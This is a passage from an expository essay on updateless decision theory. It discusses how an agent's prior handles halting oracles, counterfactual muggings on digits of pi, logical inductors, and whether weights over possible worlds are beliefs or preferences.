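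The author then pointed to a mathematical result about programs that read an endless string of answers and report how confident they are that the answers are the oracle's. If a program's confidence approaches 1 for the oracle's string and 0 for every other string, the oracle's string must be computable. A halting oracle's string is not computable, so no program can confirm a halting oracle in this sense, even in the limit.

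This is a good reason never to become certain about the box, but it doesn't justify starting with a probability of zero. People often believe things that no test could distinguish from every alternative, and honest aliens might know how their own box works. Dai was also unwilling to give an AI the author's view that only computable things fundamentally exist, because the AI might be unable to reason its way out of it.

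### Whether the prior already includes the right predictor

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to this line of argument in a comment on Dai's *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009). He argued that the universal prior combines every computable way of predicting observations, without assuming that the universe itself is computable. A person who believes in the oracle still predicts with a computable brain, so the prior already includes that person's method.

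If the person's method has a weight of 2^(−100) in the universal prior, then the prior gives any string of observations at least 2^(−100) times the probability that the person gives it. If each predictor's loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the universal prior's total loss can exceed the person's by at most 100 bits, however long they watch the box. So the fraud-prevention AI in the story should learn to trust the box's answers, even if it has no hypothesis in which the box is an oracle.

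That seems right about prediction, so the original story overstates the problem. But Dai found a betting game, using the busy beaver numbers, in which good predictions don't lead to good choices. BB(*n*) is, roughly, the longest that any program of size *n* can run before it stops, leaving out programs that never stop. These numbers eventually outgrow any sequence a program can compute.

The game uses an endless string of 1s and 0s, in which single 0s separate runs of 1s whose lengths are BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on. In each round a player bets on the next symbol. A bet on 0 pays one unit if the symbol is 0 and nothing otherwise, while a bet on 1 always pays 2^(−100) units. Someone who knows how the string works should keep betting on 1, because the runs soon become so long that the payments add up to far more than one unit before the next 0.

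The agent with the universal prior can't work out where a run ends. It gives a 0 more than a 2^(−100) chance at many easily described positions, such as twice the length of the last run, so it bets on 0 there and gets nothing. When a 0 does come, its position is too complex for the agent to have bet on it. The agent wastes rounds like this after every run, so it falls behind without limit.

The person has the advantage of knowing the string. But the method "always bet on 1" is computable, and the universal prior was supposed to do nearly as well as any computable method. By Yudkowsky's measure of loss it does nearly as well, but it loses the game. Dai concluded that a reasoner can sometimes prove that one option has a higher expected utility than another without being able to compute either utility.

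In the same discussion, Demski added that other uncomputable priors also include every computable method, so this property isn't unique to Solomonoff's.

Suppose Omega will pay an updateless agent a prize if the aliens' box is a real oracle, but only if the agent would have handed over $100 had the box been a fake. If the agent's prior is over computable worlds, the branch with the prize has zero probability, so the agent refuses however large the prize is. If its prior is over observations, as in the reply, then Omega announcing a real oracle and paying the prize is a finite string, and every finite string has positive probability. The agent will therefore hand over the $100 if the prize is large enough.

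How large the prize must be again depends on the choice of machine. At a prior of one in a million, it has to exceed about $100 million, and each further bit of complexity roughly doubles that. The agent also still has no hypothesis in which oracles exist, which matters if it cares whether they exist and not only about what it observes.

### Why a larger prior has the same trouble

Basing the prior on a more powerful machine fixes this case but not the general problem. If the machine includes a halting oracle, its programs can describe worlds with halting oracles. But it can't solve the halting problem for machines like itself, so the new prior gives zero probability to a box that can, and the same difficulty returns if the aliens claim to have one.

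Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, turned these difficulties into a general case against any single objective measure. (UD is the universal distribution, another name for the universal prior, and ASSA is an assumption about how likely one is to be any particular observer.) His first three points are about candidate measures:

1. There are infinitely many universal machines, and so infinitely many universal priors. An objective prior would need a reason to prefer one machine, and Dai says nobody knows what that reason might even look like.
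2. Computation is only a small part of mathematics. Unless we are sure that uncomputable structures don't exist, we have to give them some weight when we make decisions.
3. A measure based on set theory covers far more, but there are several set theories to choose from, and each still leaves something out.

Dai had proposed the set-theoretic measure himself. It replaces programs with descriptions in the language of a formal set theory. If the language has *n* symbols, a description of length *l* adds *n*^(−*l*) to the weight of whatever it describes. A halting oracle has a short description in this language, so it gets a reasonable prior. But the aliens might next offer a device that determines whether any given statement of set theory is true. Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently strong formal system can't define truth for its own statements, so the theory has no description of this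 device and the measure gives it a prior of zero.

Bruno Marchal replied to Dai that he found it mysterious that an AI could be stuck with the idea that uncomputable phenomena don't exist. He said that even a simple theory of arithmetic is enough to understand that they must exist. But an AI can prove theorems about halting oracles and still give zero probability to finding one in a box. Its prior would have to change before the theorems could affect what it does.

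Another of Dai's arguments needs no special device. For any prior *P* over whole numbers and any huge number *N* with a short name, the phrase "the smallest number to which *P* gives a probability below 1/*N*" is a short description of a number. A prior that favours everything with a short description ought to give that number a probability far above 1/*N*, but by definition *P* gives it less than 1/*N*. The argument resembles Berry's paradox about "the smallest number not definable in under twenty words".

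One reader of *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* answered that the phrase doesn't count as a description for Solomonoff's purposes, because no program can use it to find the number. Dai asked in reply how anyone could be so sure that uncomputable physics won't allow a device that finds it. Demski suspected that the phrase might be ill defined if it refers to all priors at once. Dai pointed out that it is well defined for any particular *P*, which is enough to defeat any proposed candidate.

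### Safety from awareness growth

The universal prior does protect an agent from having to add a simple hypothesis it had left out. If Alice had used it in the game of Chicken, she would have given the crazy predictor some weight from the start, because a program that always dares is short. Her choice would still have depended on which universal machine defined the prior. If the programs for the two types were equally long, she would swerve after a dare. If the program for the normal type were four bits shorter, the crazy type would get a probability of 1/17, below her threshold of 1/10 for swerving, and she would crash into it.

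But no canonical prior can be completely safe from awareness growth. A formal rule has to specify which hypotheses it covers and how it weights them, and anyone who understands the rule can use it to describe a hypothesis that it leaves out or gives far too little weight. So an agent can become aware of a new hypothesis just by studying its own prior.

It doesn't help to add a rule for moving to a more powerful machine whenever someone thinks of one, because the combined rule is another formal rule with the same weakness. The agent also can't just allow for everything that some computable mind could prove. When Dai suggested a language of that kind, Demski pointed out that it would contain every truth anyone can state, since for each truth some trivial program just asserts it, and the agent would need to know which programs to believe.

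Matolcsi likewise thinks that the problems of computability and of choosing a machine affect every formal prior he can think of. He concludes that defining probability by such a prior isn't very useful.

An updateless agent that starts with the universal prior should therefore stay open to revising it. When the aliens arrive, it should work out what weight it should have given halting oracles at time 0, without counting the aliens' testimony or the box's record as evidence. It also has to remember that the aliens are selling something and, like the normal predictor in Chicken, may be raising the possibility of halting oracles because they profit when the agent takes it seriously.

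## A bet on a digit of pi: how much mathematics the prior should know

A prior can contain too little mathematics for an agent to take the aliens' box seriously, but it can also contain too much. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a follow-up to Nesov's original post, Omega bets on a digit of π instead of a coin toss. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks for $100. An even digit replaces tails, an odd digit replaces heads, and the payments stay the same.

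If the agent's prior does not determine the digit, it gives "odd" probability 1/2. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950, as with a fair coin, so the agent pays. If the prior already contains all of arithmetic, it gives "odd" probability 0, so the policy is worth −$100 and the agent refuses.

The second agent does worse overall because it never wins the prize. When the digit is odd, its prior gives "odd" probability 1, so it would willingly promise to pay if the digit were even. But Omega rewards only agents that would have paid if the digit had been even. In that case, this agent's prior would have given "even" probability 1, and it would have refused. Over a hundred different digits, half of them odd, the first agent makes $495,000 and the second makes nothing.

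### Why a coherent prior already contains the digit

Not knowing a digit of π is an example of logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the idea with a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because its input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, in which case we have to observe the coin to find out. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and we haven't had time to do the calculation. This second uncertainty is logical, and we can resolve it just by thinking.

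The standard rules of probability don't allow the second kind of uncertainty. They require that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is even, its evenness follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is even. An agent that obeys the rules must then be as sure that the digit is even as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

So there is an objective prior for mathematical questions, at least for those the axioms settle. A coherent prior can assign any probability to heads on Omega's coin, but only one probability to a given digit of pi being even. Unfortunately, an updateless agent with this prior won't make the trade. No real agent could have this prior anyway, because it would need to have finished every calculation.

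### What it means for the digit to be different

The follow-up post argues that Omega can treat the digit exactly like a coin. Suppose the digit is odd and the agent's program contains a procedure for calculating it. Omega replaces the procedure's result with "even" and runs the altered program to see whether it pays. In the original mugging, Omega similarly changes what the agent believes about the coin.

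One reader asked whether the agent should also pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of the digit and offered a prize if 0 were odd. The reader argued that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if 0 were odd, or if a digit of π were different, because the answer depends on how Omega happens to work it out. The post's author replied that everything the program contains about the 10,000th digit comes from one procedure, which is easy to replace, while the parity of 0 affects almost everything. This reply seems enough to make sense of the bet on the digit, but it implies that the two cases differ only in degree.

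Omega could also tell the agent that the digit is even and see what it does. But a participant in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* pointed out that an agent that checks will find that this is false. Another participant proposed comparing proofs. When the digit is odd, "if it is even, the agent pays" and "if it is even, the agent refuses" are both true, since anything follows from a falsehood. But one of them may have a much shorter proof, and Omega could rely on that one.

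This fails if there is a short proof that the digit is odd, because that gives short proofs of both statements. One reply was that such a digit makes a poor coin, because an agent that could easily work it out in advance would never have agreed to the bet.

Mathematicians reason about false statements all the time. Garrabrant and colleagues note that in 1993 a mathematician would have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, non-modular elliptic curves would exist. Now that the theorem has been proved, strictly speaking anything follows from its negation. The 1993 answer still seems better, but their theory doesn't guarantee answers of that kind.

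### Whether to pay

Even if Omega's test is well defined, people disagree about whether to pay. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* points out that if you now think the digit is equally likely to be odd or even, you would want to build a machine that pays even after it has a proof that the digit is even. But to the machine, this would seem like being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes the same conflict between a "stupid" agent that can't compute the digit and a "smart" one that finds it obvious. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) It seems the stupid agent should pay and the smart one should refuse. But if the stupid agent had to write the smart one, it would write an agent that pays.

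Some people see no relevant difference between uncertainty about a digit of pi and uncertainty about a coin flip. One reader imagined a safe whose combination is the answer to a hard mathematical problem. You have ordinary uncertainty about the contents and logical uncertainty about the combination, but in practice the two feel the same.

Others think the difference matters. A commenter on *In defense of open-minded UDT* would pay in every mugging on a single coin toss but leaned towards never paying on a digit of π, because a world with a different digit would be inconsistent. A participant in the earlier discussion argued more fully that an updateless agent evaluates its policies over a fixed collection of possible worlds. An ordinary observation only shows the agent where it is in that collection, but a mathematical fact can show which worlds belong in it, which changes the value of the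 whole policy. The participant tentatively concluded that the agent shouldn't pay.

No consistent world has a different 10,000th digit, but the agent can't use this as a reason to refuse until it knows which parity is inconsistent. Before then, the bet looks as good as a bet on a coin. The objection should therefore convince someone who is updateless because they care about other worlds that might have existed, but it is weaker against someone who wants to follow the best plan they could have made before doing the calculation.

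Omega may also have chosen a digit it knew would win it money. It could rule this out by choosing the digit's position at random, or by tossing a coin to decide which parity wins. But then the agent is uncertain about a random event, and the bet is an ordinary counterfactual mugging, whereas the dispute is about bets on a fixed digit.

An agent could compromise by being updateless about observations but updateful about calculations. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, but it would give up the bet on π. The line between observation and calculation is also hard to draw, because an agent that reads the digit off a calculator's screen is making an observation, yet the agent learns the same thing as it would by working the digit out.

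### Thin priors

An agent that wants to keep the bet needs a prior that leaves some mathematics open. Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, calls this a thin logical prior and lists four things it should do:

1. It should stay updateless. Computing the prior more precisely must not make it start ruling out worlds because they conflict with some further mathematical fact.
2. It should contain the consequences of the agent's policies.
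3. It should let the agent learn from calculations, since the world is too complicated to handle without them.
4. It should be thin and not merely small. A small prior is a finite set of beliefs that the agent computes once and then uses to decide what to think about next. That may be stable, but all we can say about such an agent is that it does whatever looked best at one moment.

Some mathematics can be in the prior from the start. The agent then can't gain from bets on those facts, but Benson-Tilsen accepts this. Facts the agent learns later cause trouble, because learning them makes it stop caring about worlds it used to care about. This in effect changes its goals, so its earlier self has a reason to prevent the change.

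Benson-Tilsen compares a thin prior to a maximum entropy prior because it should include the agent's mathematical information and nothing else. But spreading probability evenly over the results of all calculations doesn't work. The agent's decision and Omega's prediction of it are the results of different calculations. If the prior treats them as independent, a policy of paying has a 1/2 chance of costing $100 and doesn't raise the chance of the prize. The policy is then worth −$50, so the agent refuses to pay.

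The agent will make the trade only if its prior includes the fact that Omega's prediction matches its decision but leaves out the parity of the digit. Both are mathematical facts about what some program will output. A thin prior therefore needs a way to distinguish the facts that connect a policy to its consequences from the facts the agent is betting on. Nobody has yet given a general rule for this.

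### Using an early stage of a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities of unproved mathematical statements as prices in a market. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. During trading, a separate process slowly proves theorems. The market is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

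Suppose the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 5 cents for distant digits of π. About one in ten of these shares would pay out $1, so a trader could double its money on average by buying them. To prevent this, the price has to approach 10 cents, provided there is no quick way to predict the digits. By the same reasoning, the price of "this digit is odd" approaches 50 cents. Once the market has had time to incorporate the actual digit, the price moves to $1 or $0.

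The traders in a logical inductor do calculations of their own, and its prices come to reflect the results, so an inductor that keeps running is not a thin prior. Benson-Tilsen adds that we can't recover the earlier ignorance by asking what the prices would have been if a finished calculation had come out differently.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggests stopping the inductor early. The agent uses the early prices to choose a policy for using the prices from a much later stage. If the digit is too hard to calculate by the early stage, the agent pays Omega. It can still use all the later results whenever its policy calls for them.

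The post calls this a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on when to stop. Suppose the price of "odd" is a tenth of a cent on day 10, 50 cents on day 1,000 and zero on day 1,000,000. An agent that uses the prices from day 10 gives "odd" a probability of 1/1000, below the 1/101 needed to pay, so it refuses. It pays if it uses the prices from day 1,000 and refuses if it uses those from day 1,000,000.

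The definition of a logical inductor doesn't help with the choice. It forbids only unlimited profits, and no trader can make unlimited profits in a finite number of days. We could therefore replace the prices for the first thousand days with arbitrary ones and still have a logical inductor. The theory describes how prices behave in the long run, but the updateless agent relies on the prices from a single early day.

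Stopping earlier lets the agent accept bets on easier mathematical facts, but also makes it take stranger possibilities seriously. A reader of the post warned that stopping too early could give control of an AI to beings we don't think exist, much as Lizard World does. Stopping too late could lose valuable cooperation with agents elsewhere. *Predictable Exploration*, which describes the method as a "hackish version of logical updatelessness", considers adding further stages, with each deciding how to use the next. But someone still has to choose the earliest stage that gets any power. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* finds no stage that stands out as correct, though some have most of the properties we would want.

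### The same digit every week

If Omega keeps coming back with the same coin toss, an agent with a fixed prior pays every time. It also pays every time when the bet is on a digit of π, if it always uses the same early stage. But the agent could apply Demski's eventual learning to calculations and use later stages as it gets older.

Suppose that in week *n* the agent chooses its policy using the stage it had reached by week *n*/10, and that it could have calculated the digit by week 100. It then pays until week 999 and refuses from week 1,000 onwards. If Omega switches to a new digit each week, and the digits get harder quickly enough, the agent never stops paying.

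One commenter on *In defense of open-minded UDT* suggested that a less arbitrary time to stop paying is the day the agent would have discovered the digit if Omega had never appeared. If that discovery would have taken 1,000 days, the agent would have refused a first offer on day 1,001, so perhaps it should also stop paying then. The commenter admitted that the case is confusing, because Omega revealed the digit on the first day.

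Another commenter doubted that working out the digit should make any difference. Whether the digit is even or odd, the agent will eventually find out, so on this view calculating it is like looking at the coin again. If the agent stops paying on day 1,001, it also loses the later prizes it would have received for an odd digit. By its original prior, it gives up an expected $4,950 on every further visit.

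### What a new principle would change

When Macé and colleagues doubted whether new principles for setting priors exist, they were discussing logical priors, where they think such principles may be especially important. Benson-Tilsen has a similar doubt. The answer to what would happen if a calculation came out differently may depend partly on human judgment. If it does, mathematics alone can't supply the right thin prior.

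If an open-minded agent extended the principle of indifference to digits in which it can find no pattern, it would give "odd" a prior of 1/2 and pay Omega. If it instead discovered that coherence requires certainty about every provable fact, it would give "odd" a prior of 0 and refuse to pay.

With a coin, the agent can try to separate what it has observed from what it has worked out by reflection, and revise its prior using only its reflection. That doesn't help with a digit of pi, because the agent can work out both the digit and a principle for choosing priors by reasoning alone. A principle for logical priors would have to separate the results of reasoning that belong in the prior from those the agent should treat like evidence. If someone found one, the agent could use it to choose a stage of an inductor, or use it instead of an inductor. The correct prior might then leave open many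 things the agent can prove.

Until someone finds such a principle, the safer policy is to ignore calculations only when doing so helps whatever the prior is. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* discusses a predictor with less computing power than the agent. Suppose one box contains $1,000, and the predictor puts $1 million in a second box if it expects the agent to take only that one. The agent can calculate whether the million is there. If it would use the result as a reason to take both boxes, the predictor expects this and leaves the second box empty. An agent that reliably takes only the second box gets the million.

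A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes such cases from counterfactual mugging because it is unclear what the "real prior" is when the uncertainty is logical. The agent with the two boxes gains from its policy no matter how its probabilities shift. The agent that pays Omega loses $100 if the digit is even, so it needs the right prior to know whether the bet is worth taking.

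## If all possible worlds are real: priors as facts or as preferences

An updateless agent needs the right prior to decide whether to pay Omega, but it isn't obvious what makes a prior right. The answer might depend on whether the branches that didn't happen exist anywhere. Suppose they do, along with every other possible world.

### What a prior over worlds could be about

Dai considers four interpretations in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*:

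1. Only one possible world is real, and a prior expresses beliefs about which one.
2. All possible worlds are real, and a prior expresses an agent's beliefs about which one it is in.
3. Some worlds are more real than others, and a prior measures how real each one is.
4. All possible worlds are real, and a prior measures how much an agent cares about each one.

He finds a problem with each. If only one world is real, it seems arbitrary which one. Most possible worlds contain no life, so we were also very lucky that the real one does, and we know nothing about the process that made it real. If all worlds are real and the agent is unsure where it is, then before it has observed anything it has no reason to favour one world over another. Yet it can't give infinitely many worlds the same probability, because the total would be zero if that probability were zero and more than one if it were positive.

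Degrees of reality seem just as arbitrary, and nobody has any information about them before observing anything. How much an agent cares about each world may be arbitrary too, but people are allowed to have arbitrary values. Dai therefore leans towards treating priors as preferences, though he admits that this may only add another hard problem about values.

A prior should express total ignorance, but nobody can write one down without putting information into it. Dai argues that appealing to useful information evolution built into our genes doesn't solve this problem, because if evolution learned in a roughly Bayesian way, it also had a prior, which should have expressed total ignorance.

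Updateless agents give another reason to think that a prior may be something other than a degree of belief. After Omega announces tails, the agent knows how the coin landed but still gives the heads branch a weight of 1/2. Since the agent is no longer uncertain about the coin, that weight could instead measure how real the heads world is, or how much the agent cares about what happens there.

### Worlds with an objective weight

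The best-developed version of the view that worlds have objective weights is UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Dai first proposed it on a mailing list, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano apparently reinvented it in 2011. In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) says the universal distribution is his account of what exists, and the self-selection assumption is roughly his account of what we can know about it. He is more confident of the universal distribution.

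*Summary of UDASSA* uses the universal prior, under the name "universal distribution", as a measure of what exists, so every pattern of information has a weight. An observer-moment, a brief stretch of someone's experience, is one such pattern. Under the self-selection assumption, you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all observer-moments, each with probability proportional to its weight.

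Supporters usually assume that the shortest program for an observer-moment first simulates a universe and then locates the observer inside it. If the first part takes 1,000 bits and the second takes 200, the observer-moment's weight is about 2^(−1200). Someone in the same universe who takes 203 bits to locate has an eighth of that weight, even if their experience is identical. This unequal weighting helps when a universe contains infinitely many copies of you. You can't be equally likely to be each of them, but weights that shrink as descriptions get longer can have a finite total.

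The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is open to the universal distribution as a prior, but doubts that it helps much with questions about who or where you are. In one of his examples, a million identical people wake up in numbered rooms, and the shortest way to pick one out is to write the room number in binary. On his machine, each extra digit cuts a room's weight to a third. Room 10 takes four binary digits and room 1 takes one, so under this prior you are 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10.

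He turns this into a bet. You wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking. The weights give you a 75 per cent chance of being in room 1, so a bet that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 appears to have an expected value of $5. But you make the same choice both times, so if you accept the bet, you lose $40 overall.

Carlsmith grants that room numbers probably wouldn't determine the real weights, but he also complains that nobody knows what would. The weights depend on the shortest way of locating an observer, and guessing at it feels to him like making things up. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, took Dai's halting oracle to suggest that people should be certain oracles can't exist before making the universal distribution the foundation of everything that exists.

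### The die and the ninety copies

Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, explains why he abandoned the view. He imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded your brain to a computer and will support your family if you guess correctly whether a fair ten-sided die has landed on 0. If it has, the scientist makes 90 more copies of you before you answer. Every outcome happens in some world, so there are 91 copies of you in the world with a 0 and one in each of the nine others. All the copies run the same program and give the same answer.

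If you are a random draw from these 100 copies, the probability that the die landed on 0 is 0.91. But answering "yes" supports your family in one world, while answering "no" supports them in nine. Dai would answer "no" because he decides by the weight of the outcomes he cares about, not by how many copies of him there are.

One participant replied that the case would change if you wanted something for yourself. Suppose each copy that guesses correctly gets a cake. "Yes" now produces 91 cakes and "no" produces nine, so "yes" is better if you care equally about every copy. You can still reach this answer by adding up outcomes, without asking which copy you are.

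Finney thought that if the copies had lived separate lives for a few days, the view that you were probably one of the 91 would be compelling. He agreed that you should still answer "no", and suspected that the thought experiment was flawed. Dai took the thought experiment to show that the probability was useless, since we end up ignoring it.

A reader of Dai's reposted arguments, *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, pointed out that the universal distribution might not give 0.91. Specifying one of 91 copies takes about 6.5 extra bits, so the copies would share their world's weight and the probability of a 0 would stay at 0.1. That gives the right answer for the family but the wrong one for the cakes, if you care about every copy equally. So you still have to decide which outcomes matter before you know whether to use the probability.

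Dai concluded that we don't need an objective measure, because there is nothing to draw a random sample from. The weights can express how much someone cares about each outcome, and different people can use different weights. This conclusion goes a little beyond what the die game supports. Dai assumes that the ten worlds have equal weight. If the world with the 0 had 95 per cent of the total, "yes" would be the better answer for the family too. The game gives a reason to stop sampling observers, but the weights of the worlds could still be facts. The case against such facts rests more on his other arguments, such as the lack of any reason to prefer one universal machine.

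### Two people who pay different muggers

Imagine two people, Nora and Tom, who agree that every possible world is real. To keep the numbers small, suppose there are only eighteen worlds:

- the home world, where they both know they live
- one simple world, whose shortest program is two bits shorter than the home world's
- sixteen complex worlds, whose shortest programs are each five bits longer than the home world's

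Nora cares half as much about a world for each extra bit in its program. Tom cares equally about all eighteen worlds. If they each give the home world a weight of 1, Nora gives the simple world 4 and the complex worlds 1/32 each, or 1/2 in total. Tom gives the simple world 1 and the complex worlds 1 each, or 16 in total.

Two muggers now ask each of them for $100. One mugger pays $50 in the simple world, and the other pays $50 in each complex world. Both perfectly predict who would hand over the $100 at home, and pay only those people's counterparts. The table shows the value of each payment policy, in dollars at home.

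| | Pay the mugger who rewards the simple world | Pay the mugger who rewards the complex worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | 4 × 50 − 100 = 100 | 1/2 × 50 − 100 = −75 |
| Tom | 1 × 50 − 100 = −50 | 16 × 50 − 100 = 700 |

Nora pays only the first mugger and Tom pays only the second. They agree about which worlds exist, which one they are in, how long each program is and what each mugger will do. No experiment could settle their disagreement, because neither is wrong about any of this.

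A realist could say that they disagree about one more fact, namely how real each world is. But Tom could accept that the simple world is four times as real as home and still ask why he should care about it four times as much. The realist also needs the principle that people ought to care about worlds in proportion to how real they are, which is plausible but is a principle about values.

Their choices can't show which interpretation is correct either. Expected utility multiplies each world's weight by the utility of what happens there, so only the product affects what they choose. Nora would make the same choices if she weighted every world equally but valued a dollar in the simple world four times as much as a dollar at home, and a dollar in a complex world 1/32 as much.

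If weights express care, someone who revises their prior is revising their values. Suppose Tom reflects and comes to share Nora's weights. By his old weights, this costs him $750, because he gives up the $700 from the second mugger and loses $50 to the first. If he had foreseen the change, he would have had a reason to prevent it, unless he also wanted to have whatever values he would reach by reflecting.

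Thinking of a new world is less of a threat if priors are preferences. If Tom thinks of a nineteenth world, he only has to decide how much he cares about it. He doesn't need to take weight from the others, because care, unlike probability, doesn't have to add up to one. He is extending his values to a new case, and his old self might well approve.

An objective prior would then require every rational agent to care about possible worlds in the same way. Nora and Tom already share all their evidence, so they will converge on a prior only if their values converge.

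### Why care about simple worlds?

If there is no fact about which weights are correct, an agent seems free to choose pleasant ones. A reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* suggested a "wishful thinking" prior, which favours worlds where everything happens to turn out well. The reader also asked whether a creationist and an atheist would then differ only in taste.

Dai replied that thinking something doesn't make it so. What you should do still depends on what you actually care about, and you don't switch to a wishful prior for the same reason that you don't give every outcome infinite utility. The reader objected that there are infinitely many worlds where things go well without any effort, and infinitely many where the way to succeed is to cover yourself in red body paint, and asked why we should pay special attention to the simple ones.

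Dai then asked the reader to imagine a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real, and asked whether they would respond by putting all their money into lottery tickets. If not, Dai suggested, perhaps they already cared more about simple worlds, and this is what such caring feels like from the inside. The reader called this a good point. But avoiding lottery tickets is weak evidence of what people care about, since most people avoid them because they expect to lose.

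Carlsmith objects to the values themselves. If weights express care, the person in room 1 matters 27 times as much as the person in room 10, though both are equally real and suffer equally. He accepts that someone could coherently care this way, but compares it to giving more weight to people with blond hair. The objection also applies to Nora, who cares 128 times as much about someone in the simple world as about someone in a complex one, only because the simple world's program is shorter. Tom avoids the objection, but he can't extend his equal concern to infinitely many worlds and still get finite totals.

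Observed frequencies raise a different difficulty. As another reader noted, someone who believes the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics still has to use the Born probabilities, the weights that the theory gives to branches. Suppose a quantum device shows heads with a probability of 0.9, and we run it ten times. Each of the 1,024 possible sequences happens in some branch. Only eleven of them contain nine or more heads, but together those eleven have about 74 per cent of the Born weight. The 252 sequences with exactly five heads together have about 0.15 per cent.

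When people run experiments like this, they usually see results that have high Born weight. A realist can explain this by saying that those branches are more real. If the weights only express how much we care about each branch, they can give us a reason to bet on nine or ten heads, but it is hard to see how they could explain why we keep seeing those results. Defenders of the caring view could reply that other versions of us do see five heads, and that we ask only because we are not among them. But the same is true of any result, so it doesn't explain this one.

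### Where the preferences would come from

By 2023 Dai was less sure of the whole approach. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he lists the main problems he had been trying to solve before he mostly stopped working on decision theory:

1. People seem to care specially about themselves, here and now. Such values are unstable under reflection, and updateless decision theory simply assumes that agents don't have them.
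2. Agents can race to commit themselves by thinking less, and it is unclear how to be updateless about logic.
3. The theory treats different ways of reasoning about who or where you are as different preferences. Is that correct, and if so, where do the preferences come from?
4. If a few causal decision theorists join a population of updateless agents and nobody can tell them apart, the causal decision theorists do better in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.
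5. Game theory is generally more confusing for updateless agents than for causal ones.
6. The theory assumes that agents can read their own source code, which humans can't do.
7. Nobody knows how to define what would follow if an agent's program gave a different output, or whether such definitions lead to reasonable decisions.

He thought most of these questions were wide open. The question about preferences applies directly to the caring measure. Nobody remembers choosing how much to care about worlds with longer programs, and if that degree of caring is a product of evolution, we could have evolved to care differently.

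Special concern for oneself also causes problems. Suppose a third person, Ruth, cares only about the world she turns out to be in. She refuses to pay either mugger, and would refuse Omega. On the caring interpretation she isn't mistaken about any fact, so even being updateless becomes partly a matter of values. The instability Dai has in mind is that she might have wanted to bind herself to pay if someone had asked her before she knew which world was hers.

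Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, replied that progress since then had mostly supported the intuitions behind updatelessness. She thinks the prior is subjective. She expects there to be a right class of priors, in which any two differ by at most a constant factor, but no single correct prior within it. Agents tend to do well in the universes their prior favours, and no prior is best in every universe.

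This leaves a lot open. Nora's and Tom's priors lead to opposite choices about both muggers, yet they belong to the same class, because with only eighteen worlds any two priors that give every world some weight differ by at most a constant factor. Dai said in the same exchange that he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior for Kosoy's agents turned out to be subjective or arbitrary. His emphasis had changed since 2009, when he preferred the caring interpretation because it allowed for arbitrariness.

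### A prior that is "subjectively objective"

Demski looks for a middle position at the end of *In defense of open-minded UDT*. His imaginary critic says that a prior is subjective, so an agent must trust its own. Demski suspects that people who talk this way often rely on an objective standard without noticing. For example, they start by endorsing Solomonoff's prior as a way to form beliefs, and end up believing in a multiverse of all computations where the prior gives the actual frequencies.

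He thinks updateless agents need some standard for priors. A strict subjectivist says that no coin is really fair, because each toss lands one way or the other and the probability we assign reflects only our ignorance. If Omega's coin landed tails, the most accurate prior would have given tails a probability of 1, and an updateless agent with that prior would refuse to pay. Anyone who says the agent should use 1/2 must be judging priors by something other than accuracy.

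Demski calls the correct prior "subjectively objective" and compares this to Yudkowsky's view of morality. Roughly, Yudkowsky holds that "right" refers to a fixed standard that comes from our own values. The standard doesn't change whenever our opinions do, and we can be mistaken about what it requires. But a creature with entirely different values would mean something else by "right".

As one indication of how the standard might work, Demski regards a coin as fair if he can naturally see the toss as part of a sequence that settles near 50 per cent heads and contains no other pattern he could exploit with his limited intelligence. Whether a coin is fair in this sense depends on who is judging. Suppose Omega's tosses come from a computer program that imitates randomness. Two people could both apply Demski's test correctly and disagree. One who can't find the pattern gives heads 1/2 and pays,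 while one who can work out every result in advance gives heads 0 and refuses.

In a later essay, *coherent care*, Demski says that what the prior is "in real life" is one of the main philosophical questions for supporters of updateless decision theory. He says his view is not thoroughly subjectivist, because a decision problem comes with objective probabilities, though some subject has to imagine the problem. He also allows an agent to refuse Omega because it wants utility in the real world and not in some other one. For such an agent, how the coin lands is partly a question about what it values. He says he hasn't fully worked this out.

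The middle position does explain how a single agent's prior can be mistaken. If someone picked 1/1000 on a whim and would reject it after reflection, then 1/1000 was wrong by that person's own standard. There is also a right answer for the AI that has to discover which of two priors its builders endorse, as long as the builders' reflection has a definite result. One of the originators of open-minded updatelessness commented under Demski's post that reflecting on principles would let an agent adopt an objective prior, if it came to think there was one. An agent can reflect in this way without first deciding whether it is looking for a fact about the world or about itself.

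The position guarantees much less about whether different agents will agree. If Nora would still favour simple worlds after any amount of reflection, and Tom would still care about all eighteen equally, each has the correct prior by their own standard. They would converge only if their underlying standards were the same. Humans may share enough of their psychology to converge, but Freivogel's simulated reasoners seldom reached the same equilibrium from different starting points. There is even less reason to expect convergence from agents with different origins.

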